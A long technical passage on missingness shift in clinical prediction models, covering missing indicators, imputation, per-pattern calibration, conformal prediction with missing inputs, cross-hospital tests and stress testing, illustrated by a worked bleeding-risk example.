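A model can go wrong when records start to go missing for different reasons, even if developers handle missing inputs the same way in training, testing and use. In a missingness shift, the pattern of missing records and the reasons behind it change between training and use. Formally, patients' true histories and outcomes keep the same distribution, but P(M | O, U), the probability of each missingness pattern given the observed and hidden values, changes. Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues think such changes are probably the norm (*Robust prediction under missingness shifts*, 2024). For example, doctors order more scans when scans get cheaper, and new guidelines change which tests they run.

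### When the model changes what staff record

Using a model can change the data it depends on. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, gives the example of a model that predicts cardiovascular disease from family doctors' records. Doctors often don't measure cholesterol in patients who seem healthy, so the model learns to predict a lower risk when the result is missing. Once doctors know that cholesterol matters to the prediction, they may start measuring it in more people. A missing result then no longer means the same thing as it did in the training data.

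How much a model changes doctors' habits depends on whether they can see which inputs it uses. If software runs the model in the background and only flags high-risk patients, doctors may never learn its inputs, and their habits may stay the same. A printed score chart with a box for cholesterol will probably change their habits.

Groenwold simulated 20,000 patients with one recorded predictor, which was missing for about half of them, mostly those at low risk. A model with an indicator for missing values had an AUROC of 0.699 on new patients with the same kind of gaps, compared with 0.663 for a model with complete data. The indicator model did better because the gaps carried information about a second, unrecorded risk factor. When every new patient had a measurement, it overestimated their risk by 10 percentage points on average, because it had learned that patients with a measurement tend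 to be at higher risk. When a random half of the new patients had no measurement, its AUROC fell to 0.541.

Multiple imputation without an indicator scored 0.622 with the original gaps and 0.663 with the random ones. The second score is suspiciously good because it equals the score with no gaps. Groenwold's imputation used the outcome, apparently even for the new patients, whose outcomes a clinic would not yet know. The simulation is therefore better evidence that indicators can fail than that multiple imputation solves the problem.

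### The worked example after a network failure

Suppose the second hospital starts to send its records automatically, so a clerk's hurried typing no longer affects which records arrive. A network failure then blocks 80% of the records at random. Of the 2,000 patients with a history of bleeding, 1,600 lose their record, and so do 6,400 of the 8,000 without such a history. The 8,000 patients with missing records have the same mix of histories as everyone else, so their true risk is now 10%, and 800 of them will bleed.

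| Model | Risk with a missing record | Bleeds predicted before the failure (350 occur) | Bleeds predicted during the failure (800 occur) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing indicator | 17.5% | 350 | 1,400 |
| Complete-case submodels | 10% | 200 | 800 |
| Original model, gaps filled from training records | 8.1% | 163 | 650 |
| Gaps stored as "no history" before training | 7.8% | 156 | 622 |
| Gaps stored as "no history" after training | 5% | 100 | 400 |

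Before the failure, the indicator model was the only one in the table that was right, but it now has the largest error. It overestimates the risk for 8,000 patients, so doctors may withhold blood thinners from people who need them.

If missing records aren't marked as missing, the model also can't distinguish the 8,000 patients without a record from the 1,600 whose record arrived and shows no bleed. The model trained with gaps stored as "no history" predicts a 7.8% risk for each of the 9,600, but 880 of them (9.2%) will bleed, because more patients with a history now appear to have none.

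### When the best predictor carries over

Building on a result by Zhou and colleagues, Rockenschaub and colleagues proved a theorem about when the best possible predictor in training is still the best possible predictor in use. It applies when missing values are flagged. The best predictor stays the same if missingness depends only on observed data in both settings, but generally changes if missingness depends on hidden values in either one. The theorem assumes that only the missingness differs between training and use, and that the outcome doesn't directly affect which records go missing.

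For a patient with a gap, the best prediction is an average of the risks for each possible hidden value. The weights are the shares of patients with each hidden value, among patients who have the same observed data and the same gap. A missingness shift can change the prediction only by changing these weights, which Bayes' rule breaks down as follows:

P(U | O, M) = P(U | O) × P(M | O, U) / P(M | O)

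If missingness depends only on observed data, P(M | O, U) equals P(M | O) and the fraction is 1. The weights are then P(U | O), which describes the patients and does not depend on how their records are transferred.

In the worked example, half of the patients with a history originally lost their record, compared with 20% of all patients, so the fraction was 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Among patients without a record, the share with a history was therefore 2.5 × 20% = 50%, which gives a risk of 17.5%. During the network failure, the fraction is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, the share is 20% and the risk is 10%. The random failure does harm because missingness in the training data depended on the history. If the training records had also gone missing at random, the indicator model would have learned a risk of 10%.

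Gaps that depend on the outcome, as in the head-injury example, do no harm while the reasons for them stay the same. But the outcome is unknown when the model makes its prediction, so if such gaps still occur when the model is in use and their link to the outcome changes, the theorem's guarantee does not hold. Developers can also create a shift if they use the outcome to fill gaps in the training data but cannot do so for new patients, even if records go missing exactly as before.

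### When ignoring the pattern worked better

The theorem describes an ideal predictor, which trained models only approximate. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore simulated 100,000 cases with 50 inputs, trained models with half of the values missing, and tested them on new cases with a quarter of the values missing or none. They compared multiple imputation, which does not use the pattern of missing values, with methods that can, such as single imputation plus missing indicators.

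When missingness depended only on observed data, the ideal predictor stayed the same, as the theorem requires, but the trained models got worse. Models with missingness indicators were generally slightly less robust than multiple imputation. NeuMiss, a neural network designed for incomplete inputs, did worse than predicting the average in several tests on complete data, probably because it had seen few complete cases in training. A modified version, NeuMISE, which adjusts only the positions of missing values, came closest to the ideal predictor but was less robust when the share of missing values rose.

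Ignoring the pattern helped most when missingness depended strongly on the outcome. Before the shift, the indicator model and NeuMiss predicted better than the true model with complete data, because the pattern of missing values carried information about the outcome. After the shift, they often did worse than predicting the average. Multiple imputation that used the outcome in training was among the least accurate methods before the shift, but its accuracy held up afterwards.

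These experiments used one outcome function and artificial gaps. In a further test on real birth records with a simulated outcome, the indicator model was the least robust, which it had not been on the simulated data. A developer who chooses a model by its accuracy before a shift will tend to pick one that relies on the gaps, and the experiments show that such a model can become much less accurate after the shift when the gaps are very informative.

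### Silent gaps and redundant inputs

Gaps that aren't marked as missing are harder to deal with, because a change in the rate of loss can change the best predictor even when values are lost purely at random. Zhou and colleagues show this with two inputs that hold the same fact. Suppose a pharmacy feed and an intake form both record whether a patient is vaccinated, the software stores every lost value as zero, and the outcome depends on vaccination plus some noise.

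In the training data, the pharmacy feed nearly always fails and the form nearly always arrives, so the best linear weights for the feed and the form are [0, 1]. Then the hospital repairs the feed and drops the question from the form, and the best weights become [1, 0]. The old model ignores the feed and relies on the form column, which is now almost all zeros, so it does no better than predicting the average for everyone. If the feed is instead missing 90% of the time and the form 10%, and the change swaps those rates, the best weights go from about [0.11, 0.99] to about [0.99, 0.11].

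An outdated model can also do much worse than predicting the average every time. Suppose each unit of one input raises the outcome by 3 but also lowers a second input by 3, and each unit of the second input raises the outcome by 1. The first input's two effects on the outcome cancel. Suppose also that both inputs and the outcome have random variation of equal size. If the first input disappears from the records, the old model still gives the second a weight of 1, but the best weight is now 0.1. The old model's squared error is then five times that of predicting the average.

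### Why the relative rates are enough

The hospital can't correct the model by working out from its own data how many records it loses, because the data fit more than one answer. In the worked example, the training files show a bleed for 1,000 of the second hospital's 10,000 patients. That could mean that 20% of patients had a bleed and half of those records were lost, or that 10% had one and none were lost.

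Zhou and colleagues noticed that the hospital doesn't need to know. A recorded bleed is real, whereas a blank may be real or may be a lost record. If q is the true share of patients with a history and m is the share of histories lost, the files show a bleed for (1 − m)q of patients. The true share is the same before and during the failure, so it cancels when the hospital divides the new figure by the old one:

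(1 − m_new)q / (1 − m_old)q = (1 − m_new) / (1 − m_old)

During the failure, only 400 of 10,000 files show a bleed, compared with 10% of the old files. The ratio is 4% / 10% = 0.4, whichever account of the old files is true.

The developers can now make the training data resemble the new data by deleting 60% of the recorded histories at random and retraining. Of the 1,000 patients with a recorded history, 400 keep it. The other 600, of whom 180 later bled, join the 9,000 patients who already had no recorded history, of whom 700 bled. The combined group has 880 bleeds among 9,600 patients, which gives the correct risk of 9.2%. The developers found this risk without using outcomes from the period of the failure or knowing either loss rate.

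Deleting records works only if more of them are being lost than before. If fewer are being lost, the developers can use the same reasoning to subtract patients from the blanks instead. Suppose every record starts to arrive and the files show 2,000 histories, twice as many as in the training files. For each history in the training files, there must have been another among the blanks. The developers subtract 1,000 patients and their 300 bleeds from the 9,000 blanks with 700 bleeds, which leaves 400 bleeds among 8,000 patients, or 5%.

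For a linear model with many inputs, the adjusted weights are A⁻¹(c ⊙ b). Here A holds the average product of each pair of inputs in the new data, b holds the average product of each input and the outcome in the training data, c holds the ratio for each input, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Only b requires outcomes, and it comes from the old data. (The published formula has 1 − c where its own derivation gives c.)

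### What the adjustment assumes

The method assumes that each input loses its values at random and at a constant rate, whatever the patient's other data or outcome. The worked example meets this condition even though patients with a history originally lost their records more often. The file stores blanks as "no history", so losing a "no history" record changes nothing, and the lost histories only need to be typical of the rest. The adjusted risk would be wrong if the patients with the worst bleeds lost their records most often. It would also be wrong if the mix of patients changed, because the ratio changes in the same way whether fewer histories are recorded or fewer patients have one. The ratio is also uncertain for rare diagnoses.

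When Zhou and colleagues simulated data that met these assumptions, the adjusted linear model performed nearly as well as the best possible one. In the test with two redundant inputs, the old linear model's error was 1.26 times that of always predicting the average, the adjusted model's was 0.19 times, and the best possible linear model's was 0.18 times. A boosted-tree model needed no adjustment there, since it could learn that a mark in either input was enough.

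The adjustment failed on real data. Zhou and colleagues trained models on intensive-care patients at one hospital to predict death within 48 hours, then tested them at another. When trained at the second hospital and tested at the first, the unadjusted linear model had an AUROC of 0.593, while the two adjusted versions had AUROCs of 0.540 and 0.555. The adjustments also reduced performance in the opposite direction. The hospitals probably differed in their patients and in why doctors ordered tests, as well as in how many records they lost. The method is better suited to a sudden clerical change at one institution, such as a new intake form, than to a move to another hospital.

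### Using the pattern or ignoring it

Catoire and colleagues describe a trade-off between the information gained by using the missingness pattern and the risk that a shift will distort it.

In the worked example, the indicator model and the complete-case submodels make the same predictions for patients whose records arrived. For the rest, the indicator model predicts 17.5% and the submodels predict 10%. In normal times the submodels are wrong by 7.5 percentage points for 2,000 patients, and during the failure the indicator model is wrong by the same amount for 8,000. The indicator model is therefore the better choice by the Brier score, which adds the square of the error for each patient, if the failure lasts less than a fifth of the time. This score treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, which doctors may not accept.

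Using the pattern of missing records makes sense when the gaps are flagged, the model will run where it was trained, and doctors are unlikely to change their habits in response to the model. Ignoring the pattern is safer when the model will be used at other hospitals, when its inputs are public, or when most of its accuracy comes from gaps that a new form or data feed could remove. But ignoring the pattern requires assumptions too. In the worked example, multiple imputation estimated risks of 35% and 6.2% for patients whose true risks were 30% and 5%, and a network failure would not correct those errors. Complete-case submodels do well there because only one input can be missing, and whether it is missing depends only on its own value. Catoire and colleagues show that these submodels are not reliable in general.

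A hospital that monitors arrival rates can keep both models and switch when a rate falls from 80% to 20%. It can also update the imputation. Of the 2,000 records that still arrive during the failure, 400 (20%) show a bleed, compared with 12.5% before, and filling the gaps with the new share gives the correct 10%. The update takes weeks, whereas counting bleeds would take a year. It is valid only because the failure blocks records at random. The data can't show this, so the hospital has to learn it from its network engineers.

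### Newer methods for unfamiliar gaps

Recent methods are designed to use the pattern of missing records without depending on it too heavily. In *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, Hong, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network, MissCVAE, to compress each missingness pattern into a few numbers, so that similar patterns get similar treatment. In simulations with 15 inputs that could be missing, MissCVAE and a model with missing indicators both had an error of 0.158 when nothing changed. After a missingness shift, MissCVAE's error was 0.163 and the indicator model's was 0.171. Regression imputation, which was slightly worse before the shift, had an error of 0.166 after it. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. MissCVAE's advantage was clearer for patterns absent from the training data, where its error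 was 0.196 and the indicator model's was 0.224.

Results on British primary care records were mixed. Hong and colleagues trained models in London and tested them in North East England. MissCVAE fitted the timing of chronic kidney disease better than the alternatives but ranked patients no better. For cardiovascular disease, no method ranked patients much better than chance. For deaths, a model that dropped every incomplete input fitted about as well as MissCVAE. The two regions probably differ in more than their missing records, so this is only an indirect test of missingness shift.

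Another approach is to hide extra values during training. *SHIFT* (2026) describes a cancer survival model trained with a varying share of its genetic inputs hidden. The model could then run on a group of patients for whom many of those inputs didn't exist, and it did better there than standard models that filled the gaps from similar patients. *MIRRAMS* (2025) hides values to simulate gaps that the developers have not yet seen, and warns that hiding them at a badly chosen rate can make predictions worse. Zhou and colleagues' ratio provides that rate for silent gaps, but only once some data from the new setting exist.

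If a new site never collects an input, developers have no local data on how it relates to the other inputs. *Distributionally Robust Transfer Learning with Structurally Missing Covariates* (2026), on predicting cardiac arrest outcomes across countries, allows for a range of possible relationships and selects the predictor that performs best in the worst case, rather than assuming the relationship is the same everywhere. This predictor will usually be less accurate than one that assumed the right relationship.

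Models can also learn to avoid inputs that are often missing, but changes in what gets recorded can still affect them. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) points out that a decision tree may use a test only for patients who always have it on file. If the hospital stops ordering the test for those patients, the tree will need a value that isn't there.

Developers can at least test for a shift before launch. *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (2026) trains models with 10% or 30% of values missing, tests them with up to 70% missing, and separately changes the reason for the gaps. The kind of gaps in the validation data matters even when the share of missing values stays the same. In *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (2026), Zhao, Yuan and colleagues chose among three models for 64 sets of time series,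 using validation data with either scattered gaps or one continuous gap. When the validation gaps didn't match those in the test data, the chosen model's accuracy was 1.14 percentage points lower on average, and 2.46 points lower with 30% missing. The study covered only simple series and one way of filling gaps.

In the worked example, the developers could run such a test by hiding 80% of the outside records that did arrive. The indicator model would then predict 1,470 bleeds among the 8,400 patients without a record, when only 870 occurred.

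## Checking calibration for incomplete cases

No matter how a hospital handles missing inputs, it has to compare the model's predictions with patients' outcomes. This comparison usually covers all patients together, so a model can pass it perfectly while being badly wrong about everyone whose record is missing.

In the worked example, this is true of the model whose developers stored missing records as "no history" before training.

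| Outside record | Patients | Predicted risk | True risk | Predicted bleeds | Actual bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a bleed | 1,000 | 30% | 30% | 300 | 300 |
| Shows no bleed | 7,000 | 7.8% | 5% | 544 | 350 |
| Missing | 2,000 | 7.8% | 17.5% | 156 | 350 |
| All patients | 10,000 | 10% | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The average prediction is exactly right. A calibration curve, which plots the observed frequency at each level of predicted risk, would also look perfect, because 30% of the patients with a 30% prediction bleed and 7.8% of those with a 7.8% prediction do. The miscalibration part of the Brier score, which *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works* (2025) uses to judge logistic models with missing values, would be zero. The errors appear only when we separate patients by whether their record arrived. The model predicts 194 too many bleeds among the 7,000 patients whose record shows no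 bleed, and 194 too few among the 2,000 without a record.

### Checking each missingness pattern

Analysts should therefore group cases by missingness pattern and measure calibration in each group. Two numbers describe most of what can go wrong.

Calibration-in-the-large compares a group's average prediction with its outcome rate. Statisticians usually express it as the constant they would have to add to every patient's predicted log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a bleed and the probability of no bleed) to make the predicted number of bleeds match the actual number. Zero is ideal, and a positive number means the predictions are too low on average. In the worked example, it is 0.92 for patients without a record and −0.30 for the 8,000 whose record arrived.

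The calibration slope shows whether the predictions are spread out by the right amount. It is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the prediction. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together. For the 8,000 patients whose record arrived, the slope is 1.29, because the model predicts 30% and 7.8% when the true risks are 30% and 5%. Patients without a record all have the same prediction, so a slope can't be calculated for them, but in a real model other inputs such as age would make their predictions vary.

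Analysts can then correct the predictions by adding the constant (recalibration-in-the-large) or by fitting a constant and a slope together (logistic recalibration). *Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis* tested OxMIV, a tool that estimates the risk of violence, on patients of whom 11% had the outcome, compared with 1% in its development data. OxMIV predicted 18% as many events as occurred, and its calibration-in-the-large was 2.00. Updating the constant fixed the average, and also correcting the slope, which was 0.84, added little. For a malnutrition model in use at a New York health system, however, *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* found that logistic recalibration did better, overall and in subgroups.

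In the worked example, logistic recalibration within each pattern gives the correct risks of 30%, 5% and 17.5%. A model with a missing indicator makes the same predictions, and a missingness shift would make them wrong in the same way.

Recalibration also needs complete outcomes, because the corrected risks would be too low if the hospital never learned of some bleeds. *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* measured a similar effect in 89,491 Dutch patients. Models trained on cardiovascular events identified from diagnosis codes, without medication codes, underestimated the risk (calibration intercept 0.84). Models developed only on patients with complete data overestimated it (−0.52).

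*The coverage gap in PREVENT* argues that PREVENT, a US heart-risk score, is worst calibrated for the groups most likely to lack the laboratory results it requires. Recalibration can't help patients without those results, because they never get a prediction to correct.

### Patterns with few patients

Suppose 50 patients share a pattern of missing records and their true risk is 17.5%. In about 95% of such samples, the observed rate will fall within 1.96 × √(0.175 × 0.825 / 50) = 10.5 percentage points of the true risk, or between 7% and 28%. The wrong prediction of 7.8% lies inside that range, so 50 patients may not be enough to show that it is wrong. The margin is about 3 points with 600 patients and 1.7 points with all 2,000. An analyst who checks 40 well-calibrated patterns should expect about two to look wrong by chance.

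The simplest remedy is to merge patterns of missing data. A hospital can group patients by which source's records are missing, since one failed transfer may leave a dozen fields blank. It can also check one input at a time, which replaces the 1,024 possible patterns of ten inputs with ten overlapping groups, such as "everyone without a cholesterol result". But merging can hide errors, just as the overall average can, so it works best for patterns that probably have the same cause.

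Shrinkage keeps the patterns separate but pulls the estimate for each one towards a common rate:

adjusted rate = (bleeds in the pattern + k × common rate) / (patients in the pattern + k)

Suppose 15 of the 50 patients bled (30%), the rate among all patients with incomplete files is 17.5%, and k is 100. The adjusted rate is (15 + 17.5) / 150 = 21.7%. A pattern with 300 bleeds among 1,000 patients would get 28.9%, because the adjustment has less effect on a larger group. k should be smaller when the true rates differ more between patterns, and 100 is about right if those rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. When patients also differ in age and other inputs, analysts can shrink the recalibration constant instead of the raw rate.

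*Pattern-Calibrated Multimodal Prediction under Blockwise Missingness* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar idea into the model itself. Its method, MOSAIC, is for patients who lack whole kinds of data, such as clinical notes or images. For each pattern of missing data, MOSAIC first fits a preliminary model to patients from all patterns, using only the kinds of data available in that pattern. It then estimates a correction from the patients who have that pattern. MOSAIC helped most when those patients were few and their best predictions differed appreciably from everyone else's.

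### Conformal prediction

Even a well-calibrated risk estimate of 17.5% may be too uncertain to act on. Conformal prediction expresses that uncertainty by giving each patient a set of possible outcomes instead of one answer. For a yes/no outcome, the set can contain "bleed", "no bleed", both or neither. The share of patients whose set contains the true outcome is called conformal coverage, and the aim is to keep it at or above a chosen level, such as 90%.

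The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a finished model and a separate group of calibration patients whose outcomes are known:

1. Give each calibration patient a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. A surprising outcome gets a high score.
2. Sort the n scores from low to high, and take the one at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, as the threshold.
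3. For a new patient, compute the score that each possible outcome would have, and include every outcome whose score is no higher than the threshold.

This works because a new patient who resembles the calibration patients is equally likely to rank anywhere among them by score. The new patient's score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold, however bad the model is. This requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the patients carries no information.

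Suppose the hospital calibrates on the 10,000 patients in the worked example, using the model that predicts 30% or 7.8%. Among patients who did not bleed, the 8,300 with a 7.8% prediction score 0.078 and the 700 with a 30% prediction score 0.30. Among patients who bled, the 300 with a 30% prediction score 0.70 and the 700 with a 7.8% prediction score 0.922. The threshold is the 9,001st lowest score, which is 0.70.

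Mondrian calibration sets a separate threshold for each group. Here the threshold is 0.30 for patients whose record arrived and 0.922 for patients whose record is missing. The table shows the results for new patients in these groups.

| Outside record | Set with one threshold | True outcome in set | Set with a threshold for each pattern | True outcome in set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a bleed | Bleed or no bleed | 100% | No bleed | 70% |
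| Shows no bleed | No bleed | 95% | No bleed | 95% |
| Missing | No bleed | 82.5% | Bleed or no bleed | 100% |
| All patients | | 93% | | 93.5% |

With one threshold, conformal coverage is above target overall but only 82.5% for patients without a record. Mondrian calibration sets a separate threshold for patients with and without a record. Those without one then get a prediction set containing both outcomes, so the doctor knows the model can't rule out a bleed. But patients with a bleed on file now get "no bleed" alone, although 30% of them will bleed. The method still meets its target because these patients belong to the group whose record arrived, and coverage across that group is 91.9%. The guarantee is an average over each group, so coverage can fall below target in smaller groups within it.

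Mondrian calibration also works poorly for small groups. If the coverage target is 90% and a group has fewer than nine calibration patients, every prediction set for that group must include every possible outcome. With 50 patients, the group's actual coverage typically differs from the target by about 4 percentage points.

### Borrowing patients from other patterns

When few calibration patients share a pattern of missing inputs, *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) proposes creating more by deleting values from other patients' records. The paper deals mainly with predictions of quantities, where the prediction set is a range. It proves that filling in missing inputs and then applying conformal prediction gives the right conformal coverage on average, whatever the reasons for the gaps. But coverage falls well short for some patterns, especially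 when the most informative inputs are missing.

Suppose a new patient lacks inputs A and B. CP-MDA-Exact keeps only the calibration patients who have every other input, deletes A and B from their files, and sets the threshold from the altered files. If there are many inputs, few calibration patients may qualify. CP-MDA-Nested keeps every calibration patient and deletes A and B from all their files. If a calibration patient also lacks C, the method temporarily hides C from the new patient's file when it compares the two. This uses all the data, but the ranges tend to be too wide.

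Both methods were tested on 28,855 severely injured patients, predicting the level of platelets, which help blood to clot. Both brought conformal coverage for individual missing-data patterns closer to 90% than the standard method did. The comparison left out seven patterns with 200 patients or fewer, where borrowing from other patterns matters most.

The proof for both methods requires that data be missing completely at random (MCAR) and that the outcome not depend on which inputs are missing once all the inputs are known. In the worked example, deleting records from the other 8,000 patients would produce a calibration group in which 10% bleed, while 17.5% of the patients it is meant to represent bleed.

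*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (Zaffran, Josse and colleagues, 2024) showed that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. A method that guarantees conformal coverage for every pattern of missing data, whatever the data look like, must usually give patients with very rare patterns a set that contains every possible outcome. In the paper's simulations, a more flexible version of the deletion method still worked for many kinds of gaps that were not completely random, but it failed when the pattern carried information about the outcome, unless the filled-in values were accurate enough.

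*Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) corrects the mismatch by weighting. The method fills in the calibration patients' missing values with random draws, deletes values to match the new patient's pattern of missing values, and gives more weight to the altered files that look most like those of real patients with that pattern. A classifier trained to distinguish the altered files from the real ones supplies the weights. With the correct weights, the guarantee holds even for data missing not at random (MNAR). The weights depend only on visible inputs and outcomes, so the method never needs the hidden values. In the worked example, it would give more weight to patients who bled. For a pattern with almost no real patients, however, the classifier has to extrapolate.

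In a simulation with ten inputs, filling in missing values and using one threshold for all cases gave conformal coverage of 90.6% overall but only 61.8% for the worst pattern of missing inputs. The weighted methods reached the target for every pattern, with prediction ranges about 30% narrower than those of CP-MDA-Nested. Leaving out the weights lowered coverage for the worst pattern only to about 89%, so most of the improvement came from matching the patterns. But values were missing completely at random in this simulation, so it gives little evidence of how well the weights work when they are most needed.

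*Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method with a guarantee that is easier to meet. For each input, the method guarantees conformal coverage across the group of people who lack that input, without filling in any values. The guarantee holds whatever the reasons for the gaps, but it doesn't extend to each combination of missing inputs.

All these methods need the calibration patients' outcomes. *Multiply Robust Conformal Risk Control with Coarsened Data* (Paul, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) adjusts for missing outcomes, but only if they are missing at random (MAR) given the recorded data.

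### A test across 82 hospitals

The most extensive test of calibration by missingness comes from intensive care. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used patients' first day of data to predict whether they would die in hospital. The data came from eICU, with 106,488 records from 82 hospitals, and MIMIC-IV, with 58,879 patients from six care units of a single hospital.

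They used separate hospitals or units to train the model, choose the groups, set the thresholds and test the results. To choose the groups, they found the measurement whose share of missing values varied most between sites, and split patients by whether their file contained it. In eICU, this was urine output in half of the ten runs and blood bicarbonate in the other half. They then set a separate threshold for each group, with a target of 90% coverage. The table shows how far conformal coverage was above or below the target, in percentage points, in the worse group.

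| Data | Model | One threshold | Thresholds by missingness | Thresholds by predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | Logistic regression | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| eICU | Boosted trees | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| eICU | Neural network | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| MIMIC-IV | Logistic regression | 8.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| MIMIC-IV | Boosted trees | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| MIMIC-IV | Neural network | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

Setting thresholds by missingness reduced the gap in all six comparisons, by a median of 1.9 points. The improvement was statistically clear in all but one, boosted trees on eICU, where the two methods gave different sets to only about 1% of patients.

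Dividing patients into three groups by predicted risk did better than dividing them by missingness in five of the six comparisons, even though the table measures the gap in the missingness groups. It did better in all six on a broader panel, which checked patients with and without each of 46 to 106 measurements. For boosted trees on eICU, the worst gap on the panel was 2.0 points with risk groups and 11.6 with missingness groups. The prediction sets were somewhat larger with risk groups, averaging 1.03 outcomes instead of 0.95. An average below one means some patients got an empty set, which is of no use to a doctor.

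A likely reason is that patients with and without a measurement differ mainly in how sick they are, and the predicted risk already reflects that. Risk groups would not help in the worked example, where the model predicts a 7.8% risk both for patients with no history and for patients without a record. You and colleagues also note that risk groups change whenever the hospital updates its model, and that they don't generally guarantee conformal coverage for patients who lack a measurement.

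Good overall conformal coverage can also hide poor coverage of the most important outcome. With boosted trees and missingness thresholds on eICU, the prediction set contained the true outcome for 89.5% of patients, but it contained "death" for only 16.1% of those who died. Calibrating by risk and outcome together raised that share to 90.8%, but 63.7% of patients then got a set containing both death and survival.

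### Why pooled results mislead

The gaps in the table come from pooling the test patients of all hospitals. When You and colleagues measured the gap within each of 76 eICU hospitals and averaged the results, the gain from missingness thresholds shrank to 0.45 points for logistic regression and 0.04 for the neural network, and the gap for boosted trees was 0.23 points larger than with one threshold. None of these differences was statistically clear after adjustment for multiple comparisons, so the larger gap for boosted trees may be due to chance.

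Pooling can mislead because errors in opposite directions cancel out. You et al. construct an example in which each missingness group has conformal coverage of exactly 90% when two hospitals are pooled. Coverage for patients without the measurement is 100% at one hospital and 80% at the other, and the reverse is true for patients with the measurement.

Pooling also gives more weight to hospitals where a group is common. Suppose two hospitals have 1,000 patients each, and 900 lack a urine measurement at the first but only 100 at the second. If conformal coverage for these patients is 91% at the first hospital and 75% at the second, the pooled figure is 89.4%, which looks fine. The average of the two hospitals is 83%. In general, for a given group of patients,

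pooled error = average error across hospitals + Cov(p / p̄, e)

where e is a hospital's error for the group, p is the group's share of that hospital's patients and p̄ is the average share. The average and the covariance both weight hospitals by size. In this example, the average error is −7 points and the covariance is +6.4, which leaves −0.6.

Both effects mattered in eICU. For boosted trees, a pooled gain of 0.52 points became a loss of 0.19 when You and colleagues gave each hospital the same weight in both groups. For logistic regression, the gain was 1.78 points after this reweighting but fell to 0.72 when they measured the gap within hospitals, almost entirely because errors no longer cancelled.

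However, results for single hospitals are noisy. In a simulation based on the two-hospital example, with 25 test patients per group at each hospital, the comparison favoured the wrong method or ended in a tie 64% of the time. With 1,000 patients per group, this happened 2% of the time. A report on several hospitals should therefore give both the pooled and the within-hospital results, with the number of patients behind each.

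### Deleting whole sources from linked data

These checks can assess a model only on the gaps already in a hospital's records. To learn how it would perform with other gaps, testers can delete records from linked data and see which predictions go wrong. The model stays fixed during this stress test, though developers can also delete records when training a model. Sisk and colleagues assumed that records go missing for the same reasons in testing and in use, but testers don't need that assumption for the stress test.

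Testers should delete whole sources, such as everything from one hospital or pharmacy, because real failures rarely remove scattered single values. They should delete them before the hospital's software turns the records into model inputs, so that the test also catches software that stores a lost record as "no history". They can base the size and pattern of the deletions on the hospital's own logs, or on studies of how often record matching fails for patients of different ages. In at least one version of the test, whether a record is deleted should depend on its contents.

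Suppose the hospital in the worked example has obtained all 10,000 records from the second hospital. It could delete 2,000 of them in three ways. It could delete them at random, as a network fault might. It could delete 1,000 from patients with a history of bleeding and 1,000 from the rest, as hurried typing in the emergency room did in the original example. Or it could delete 100 from patients with a history and 1,900 from the rest, as might happen if the second hospital's outpatient clinics stopped sending files while its wards continued. The table shows the bleeds among the patients without a record in each case.

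| Cause of the loss | Actual bleeds | Predicted with a missing indicator | Predicted by complete-case submodels | Predicted with gaps stored as "no history" after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network fault | 200 | 350 | 200 | 100 |
| Hurried typing | 350 | 350 | 200 | 100 |
| Outpatient files stop | 125 | 350 | 200 | 100 |

No model is right in every row. The arrival rate is 80% in all three rows, so staff who monitored only that rate would see no difference. The errors would also change treatment. If doctors withhold blood thinners from patients with a predicted risk above 15%, doctors using the indicator model would withhold them from all 2,000 patients in every row, although the actual average risk is above 15% only after hurried typing.

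For each kind of record loss, testers should measure calibration and conformal coverage by missingness pattern, and count the patients whose treatment would change. They should take outcomes from the linked data, then repeat the test with local outcomes to see how much an ordinary check would miss. Using the linked Massachusetts data, Kar and colleagues concluded that five kinds of model were about equally susceptible to missing records, so a different algorithm probably won't remove the need for this test.

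A stress test can reveal only the failures its designers thought of, and linked data also have gaps. Lee and colleagues note in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model* that patients whose records can't be linked to claims may differ in their insurance and in how they seek care. Tests on linked data leave these patients out, so the hospital has to check its predictions for them another way, such as by phoning a random sample.

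## Deciding when to predict, fetch the record or abstain

A hospital that flags missing records and checks its model's calibration still has to decide what to do when a patient's record is missing. The model can predict without the record, someone can try to get it, or the model can abstain.

### Chow's rule and the answer rate

In selective prediction, a model answers only when it is likely enough to be right. The standard way to set the limit is Chow's rule, from papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the model gives its most likely outcome a probability of p_max, answering costs 1 − p_max on average, so the model should abstain when that is more than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes out the rule for a yes/no outcome, where p is the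 probability of "yes":

- answer "yes" if p > 1 − c
- answer "no" if p < c
- abstain if c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c

With c = 0.1, the model answers only if it gives one outcome a probability above 90%. If c is above 0.5, it never abstains, because the more likely of two outcomes is right at least half the time.

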